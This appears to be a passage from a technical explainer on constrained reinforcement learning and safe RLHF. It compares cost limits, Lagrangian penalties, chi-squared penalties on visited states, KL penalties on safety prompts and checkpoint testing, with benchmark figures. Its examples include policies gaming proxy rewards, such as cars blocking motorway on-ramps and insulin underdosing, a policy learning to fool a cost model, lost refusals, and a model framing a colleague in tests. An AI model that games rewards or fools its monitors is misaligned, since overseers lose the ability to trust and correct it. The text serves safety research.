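A KL limit treats a harmless synonym and a command that wipes a disk alike. To distinguish them, a constraint needs information from developers about which behaviour matters. Several methods use such information, and some have worked much better than a KL limit on actions. At practical settings, though, their formal guarantees are mostly weak or cover only averages.

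| Method | What it limits | What developers need beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Cost limit | Expected total cost | A cost function that recognises the harm |
| Penalty on visited states | Divergence from a base policy in states and actions | A base policy worth staying close to |
| KL on safety prompts | Change in the responses to those prompts | Representative prompts and a model that already answers them well |
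| Tests between checkpoints | Nothing, but they estimate how often harm occurs | Test prompts and a way to judge the answers |

### A limit on expected cost

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the algorithm in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, gives an agent a cost function as well as a reward. A robot might incur a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a dangerous area. The expected discounted cost $J_C$ must stay below a limit $\ell$ that the designer chooses. Each update maximises the reward surrogate under two conditions:

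$$J_C(\text{old}) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{old}},\, a \sim \text{new}}\big[A_C(s,a)\big] \le \ell, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\text{old}}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new} \,\|\, \text{old}) \le \delta,$$

where $A_C$ is the advantage computed from costs instead of rewards. The cost condition limits the predicted cost of the new policy, and the KL condition is there to keep the prediction accurate. If the current cost is 20 and the limit is 25, an update may raise the predicted cost by at most 5.

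CPO computes its step with the same methods as TRPO. When no step inside the trust region can meet the cost limit, CPO leaves the reward out of the update and takes the step that lowers the cost most per unit of KL.

The prediction can be wrong, because the new policy visits different states. *Constrained Policy Optimization* proves a limit on the damage:

$$J_C(\text{new}) \le \ell + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

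where $\varepsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The possible excess has the same form as the earlier limit on lost return. At the same settings it is again 1,400 where the total cannot exceed 100, so the bound excludes nothing. To keep the excess below 1, $\delta$ would have to be about $5 \times 10^{-9}$. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends this analysis, acknowledges that its own bound also loosens as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and that neither analysis accounts for errors in estimating costs and advantages from samples.

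In the original experiments, CPO kept the cost much closer to the limit than its bound guarantees. The tasks required simulated robots to run in circles without leaving a safe zone, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. A fixed penalty on cost was hard to set. On one task, a robot trained with a penalty coefficient of 1 incurred very high costs, while one trained with a coefficient of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

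### PPO with an adjustable penalty

The Lagrangian version of PPO replaces the fixed coefficient with a multiplier $\lambda$ that changes during training. PPO maximises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and after each batch the algorithm sets

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - \ell)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty grows while the cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. Because the multiplier reacts only after a violation, policies during training can exceed the limit even if the final one does not.

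Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots navigate around hazards. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000. Averaged over 18 environments, with unconstrained PPO scaled to 1, the final policies scored:

| Method | Return | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
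| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |

CPO removed only about 40% of the excess cost, which Ray and colleagues attribute to its approximations. They also left out the original method's learned predictor of future failures, which had almost completely compensated for such errors in the earlier tests. The Lagrangian methods met the limit much more reliably, but partly by earning little reward, and PPO-Lagrangian's return was zero on the six tasks with a four-legged robot.

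In later benchmarks, Lagrangian PPO achieves a better trade-off between cost and reward on easier tasks. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a successor to Safety Gym, Lagrangian PPO cut costs by 98% and lost 45% of the reward on tasks with a speed limit. Its costs also swung around the limit more visibly than CPO's. A controller that responds to the trend in the cost as well as its current level reduced the swings. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) had combined such a controller with PPO, using clipped surrogates for both the cost and the reward.

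*CSPO* (2026) compares twelve methods on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25. CPO's average cost was 19.6 for a running four-legged robot but 33.3 for a car that had to press buttons. PPO-Lagrangian averaged 24.3 and 25.8 on the same tasks. The paper's own method, which corrects violations more strongly where the cost is less sensitive to the parameters, averaged 24.5 and 23.4. The theory does not guarantee costs this close to the limit, but they are close enough for the methods to be useful in practice.

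### What an average cost hides

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still have some very bad episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) reports the distribution of costs for a simulated car during training:

| Method | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian with a controller | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian on the worst cases | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
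| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

CPO and the controller version lowered the mean but not the 99th percentile. Sauté adds the remaining cost budget to the state, so the policy can react when little is left, and penalises the agent once the budget runs out. The task score was slightly lower than without a constraint (2.81 compared with 2.96). The choice of statistic can therefore matter more than the choice of optimiser for rare harm.

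All these methods also have to learn what is unsafe. Ray and colleagues point out that standard methods that don't store old data must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. That is acceptable in a simulator but not for a robot that works next to people.

A more basic objection is that someone has to write the cost function. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints merely shift the difficulty from designing a reward to designing constraints. Ray and colleagues argue that developers can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that costs transfer better between tasks, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. Their argument is plausible for harms that people can name in advance, but it does not help with an exploit that nobody has thought of, or with a cost model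 that the policy learns to fool.

### Cost limits for language models

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024) applies the same idea to language models. It trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harmfulness. It then trains the policy to maximise reward minus the usual KL penalty for diverging from the reference model, subject to a limit on expected cost.

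*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains why the limit applies to the expected cost. Ideally, every possible response would have a cost below zero, but that problem is hard to solve with neural networks, so researchers limit the average cost instead. Since costs can be negative, very harmless responses can offset harmful ones. If 10% of responses have a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of −0.2, the average is −0.08, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is harmful.

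Researchers have proposed several stricter versions. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) points out that Lagrangian guarantees hold only for an average over the policies in a run, and that averaging the parameters of a large model is not possible. It uses a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost exceeds the limit, and proves that the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most a small amount. It still constrains only the expected cost, because it argues that a limit on every response is too brittle to optimise. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a method called RAD that instead constrains the whole distribution of costs, which addresses the problem of averages more directly.

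Such constraints also work with GRPO. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics to give shorter answers without losing accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of problems correctly, compared with 89.1% for PPO-Lagrangian. The constraints applied to correctness and format, so the experiment supports the optimisation method but is not evidence about harm.

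### How similar actions can lead to different states

Some harm comes from the states a policy reaches rather than from any single action. Suppose each episode lasts 1,000 steps. At each step, the old policy switches off a safety alarm with probability 0.0001, and nobody switches it back on. An update raises this probability to 0.001. While the alarm is on, the KL from the new policy to the old is only 0.0014 nats per step, but the probability that the alarm is off by the end of the episode rises from 9.5% to 63%.

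In a medical example from Laidlaw and colleagues, a simulated policy doses insulin for patients with diabetes, and its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range.

They prove that no penalty on the average divergence between action distributions can guarantee an improvement in every environment. For any such penalty, they construct an environment in which a policy does better on the proxy reward minus the penalty but worse on the true reward. Like the alarm example, their construction has a small probability per step of moving from a good state to a bad one. The penalty in the theorem averages over steps, so it becomes tiny in long tasks. A KL for the whole episode would not shrink in this way, and in the alarm example it is about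 0.9 nats, which is large enough to notice easily.

### A penalty on visited states

The alternative is to compare the states and actions that each policy visits. The *occupancy measure* $\mu(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Laidlaw and colleagues measure the distance from a base policy with the $\chi^2$ divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_{\text{new}}(s,a) - \mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}.$$

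Their theorem assumes that the proxy reward has a positive correlation $\rho$ with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Let $G$ be the change in average true reward and $\tilde G$ the change in average proxy reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

$$G \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

To prove the theorem, let $Z$ and $\tilde Z$ be the true and proxy rewards, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The difference $\tilde Z - \rho Z$ is the part of the proxy uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy, and its variance there is $1-\rho^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to the new policy can raise the average of that difference by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$. The average under the new policy is $\tilde G - \rho G$, and rearranging gives the theorem.

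If $\rho = 0.6$ and $\chi^2 = 0.25$, the subtracted term is 0.4. The same inequality limits the rise in the proxy reward to 0.5 standard deviations, so the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the rise exceeds 0.4. The guaranteed gain is at most 0.17. In some environments the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement for any policy, even though a better policy exists. Still, this bound has no factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, and it applies to the true reward, which the trust-region theorem does not cover.

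To use this guarantee, a developer has to know $\rho$, which requires true rewards for a sample of the base policy's behaviour. The base policy also has to visit every state and action that the new policy visits. It has to perform well too, because the guarantee is only relative to its performance. One candidate for the base policy would be a pessimistic imitation of trusted people.

A limit on the $\chi^2$ divergence restricts increases in rare behaviour much more tightly than a comparable KL limit. For small changes, the $\chi^2$ divergence is about twice the KL divergence, so a $\chi^2$ limit of 0.02 is comparable to a KL limit of 0.01 nats. That $\chi^2$ limit lets an event's probability rise from one in a million to 0.014%, while the KL limit lets it rise to 0.16% or 1.0%, depending on the direction of the KL divergence.

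This difference also matters for heavy-tailed rewards. Kwa and colleagues' argument about responses also applies to visited states, so measuring the KL over those states does not solve the problem. In the earlier example, rewards above 10,000 became a billion times more common with a KL of only 0.02 nats. The $\chi^2$ divergence of that change is about one million, so a $\chi^2$ limit would rule it out. Such a limit fails only when the tail is so heavy that the reward has no finite variance.

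### Results in traffic, pandemic, glucose and RLHF settings

Nobody can compute the occupancy measure of a large policy exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from those of the base policy, and use its output to estimate the divergence. PPO then maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty based on this estimate, so the method does not impose a hard limit on the divergence.

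In the traffic task, a few automated cars influence the flow of human drivers. The proxy reward is average speed, which the cars can raise by blocking the on-ramps of a motorway, and the true reward is based on commuting time. In the pandemic task, the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out political costs. For RLHF, a large reward model provides the true reward and a smaller one the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, in thousands for traffic and glucose:

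| Setting | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visited states and actions | $\chi^2$ on visited states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Same as on actions | 16.94 |

The advantage is largest for glucose, where the $\chi^2$ penalty achieved about 86% of the gain from training on the true reward and the KL on actions was no better than the base policy. In the pandemic task, the $\chi^2$ penalty achieved only about 11% of the corresponding gain. In traffic, the KL on actions came close to the best result. Results with a penalty on visited states can also vary more across seeds. In traffic, a KL on states alone had a similar median to the KL on actions, but its standard deviation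 across seeds was 22.6 thousand, compared with 0.05 thousand for the KL on actions.

These comparisons use the best coefficient for each method, chosen using the true reward. A developer who cannot observe the true reward cannot choose the coefficient this way, although the penalties on visited states also did well over a wider range of coefficients.

For a language model that only writes text, the two kinds of KL are the same. Only one sequence of tokens can produce each text, so two models that choose tokens with the same probabilities also produce each text equally often. The RLHF result therefore compares KL with $\chi^2$, and the difference between them is smaller than the variation across seeds. Laidlaw and colleagues expect visited states to matter more for models that use tools or hold long conversations, where different actions can lead to the same state and the environment is unpredictable.

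When no good base policy exists, correcting the reward may work better than keeping the trained policy close to the base. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) ask people to compare the trained policy's behaviour with that of a mediocre reference policy. They then train a network to correct the proxy reward, mainly by lowering it for behaviour that the proxy overrated. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. It changes the policy's objective without limiting how far the policy moves.

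### Limits on safety prompts

A developer who mainly wants to preserve refusals can measure the change where refusals occur. The simplest way is to add a second KL penalty to the objective, computed on a fixed set of safety prompts:

$$-\,\beta_{\text{safe}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{safety}}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

In the earlier policy with two weights, training lowered $w_1$ by 0.2, and refusals on the safety input $(10, 1)$ fell from 95% to 72%. A penalty on that input would favour raising $w_2$ by 2 at the same time. The two changes would cancel on the safety input, so refusals would stay at 95%. The policy would still learn the training task because the training input does not involve $w_2$.

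Protection on one prompt transfers only partly to others. For example, the penalty does not cover a second harmful request with the input $(10, 0.5)$, which the original policy refuses 81% of the time. The refusal rate falls to 37% after training without the penalty and to 62% after training with it. The developer would see no change on the prompts that the penalty covers.

A KL penalty also preserves whatever the reference model does wrong. For example, it would have worked against the training that taught Llama to go back to refusing after starting a harmful response. Training on examples of good refusals, or limiting a measured cost on the same prompts, does not have this drawback.

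The timing of safety examples seems to matter. In Guo and colleagues' supervised experiments, extensive safety training beforehand did not prevent the loss of refusals, but a few safety examples afterwards restored them. This favours mixing safety examples into later training, or adding them at the end, over relying on earlier safety training. The experiments measured refusals on a benchmark, so the result may not extend to subtler misconduct, such as deception by an agent.

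Another approach protects parameters instead of outputs, by penalising $\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F_{\text{safe}}\,\Delta\theta$. Once the developer has computed the matrix $F_{\text{safe}}$, training needs no safety prompts. The full matrix is too big for a large model, so developers commonly keep only its diagonal, which ignores how changes in different parameters combine. In the two-weight example, the compensated update has a diagonal penalty of 0.19 nats although the refusals on the protected input do not change. If both weights fall together, by 0.1 and 1, the diagonal penalty is 0.048 nats, half the value of the full quadratic form.

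Even the full matrix describes only small changes around one policy, so a developer would have to recompute it during training. Springer and colleagues' overlap score, which uses the same quadratic form, also missed one of the damaging datasets.

### Tests between checkpoints

Developers can also test behaviour directly by running each checkpoint on a set of prompts and counting harmful answers. This detects changes whatever their cause, including a flawed reward or a shared parameter, and requires no theory of how the network generalises. Developers can then reject an update whose measured results are worse than predicted, a safeguard that TRPO lacks.

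A test estimates the rate of harm from a sample and does not stop the policy from changing. If none of 1,000 independent responses is harmful, the true rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. A service with a million conversations a day could therefore still have up to about 3,000 harmful ones daily. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million independent responses with none harmful.

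*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds such a test into training. Its algorithm, HC-RLHF, trains a candidate model on one set of prompts and uses a held-out set to compute an upper bound on expected harm that holds with a chosen probability. If the bound is above the threshold, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. Unlike the trust-region bounds, this guarantee is informative at realistic settings. But it covers only average harm as scored by the cost model, on prompts from the same distribution as the held-out set.

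Repeated testing weakens the guarantee unless the developer corrects for it. Suppose 100 checkpoints are all too harmful and each has a 5% chance of passing. With fresh prompts for every test, the probability that at least one passes is 99.4%. To keep the overall chance of error at 5%, each test can have only a 0.05% chance of error, and 1,000 harmless responses then support an upper limit of 0.76% on the harm rate instead of 0.3%.

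The choice of tests matters as much as their number. Golechha et al. would have missed most of the misconduct by one of their Olmo models if they had not included a scenario in which a model could frame a colleague. Tests can also miss behaviour that appears only after an event they do not include.

A developer can use a KL limit to work out how long a test result stays valid, provided the KL is measured over whole responses to the test prompts. Suppose a test shows that at most 0.3% of responses are harmful, and each later update has a KL of at most 0.01 nats per response from the old policy to the new one. The harmful rate could then be as high as about 1.8% after one update and about 50% after ten. A developer who wanted to be sure the rate stayed below 2% would have to test again after every update.
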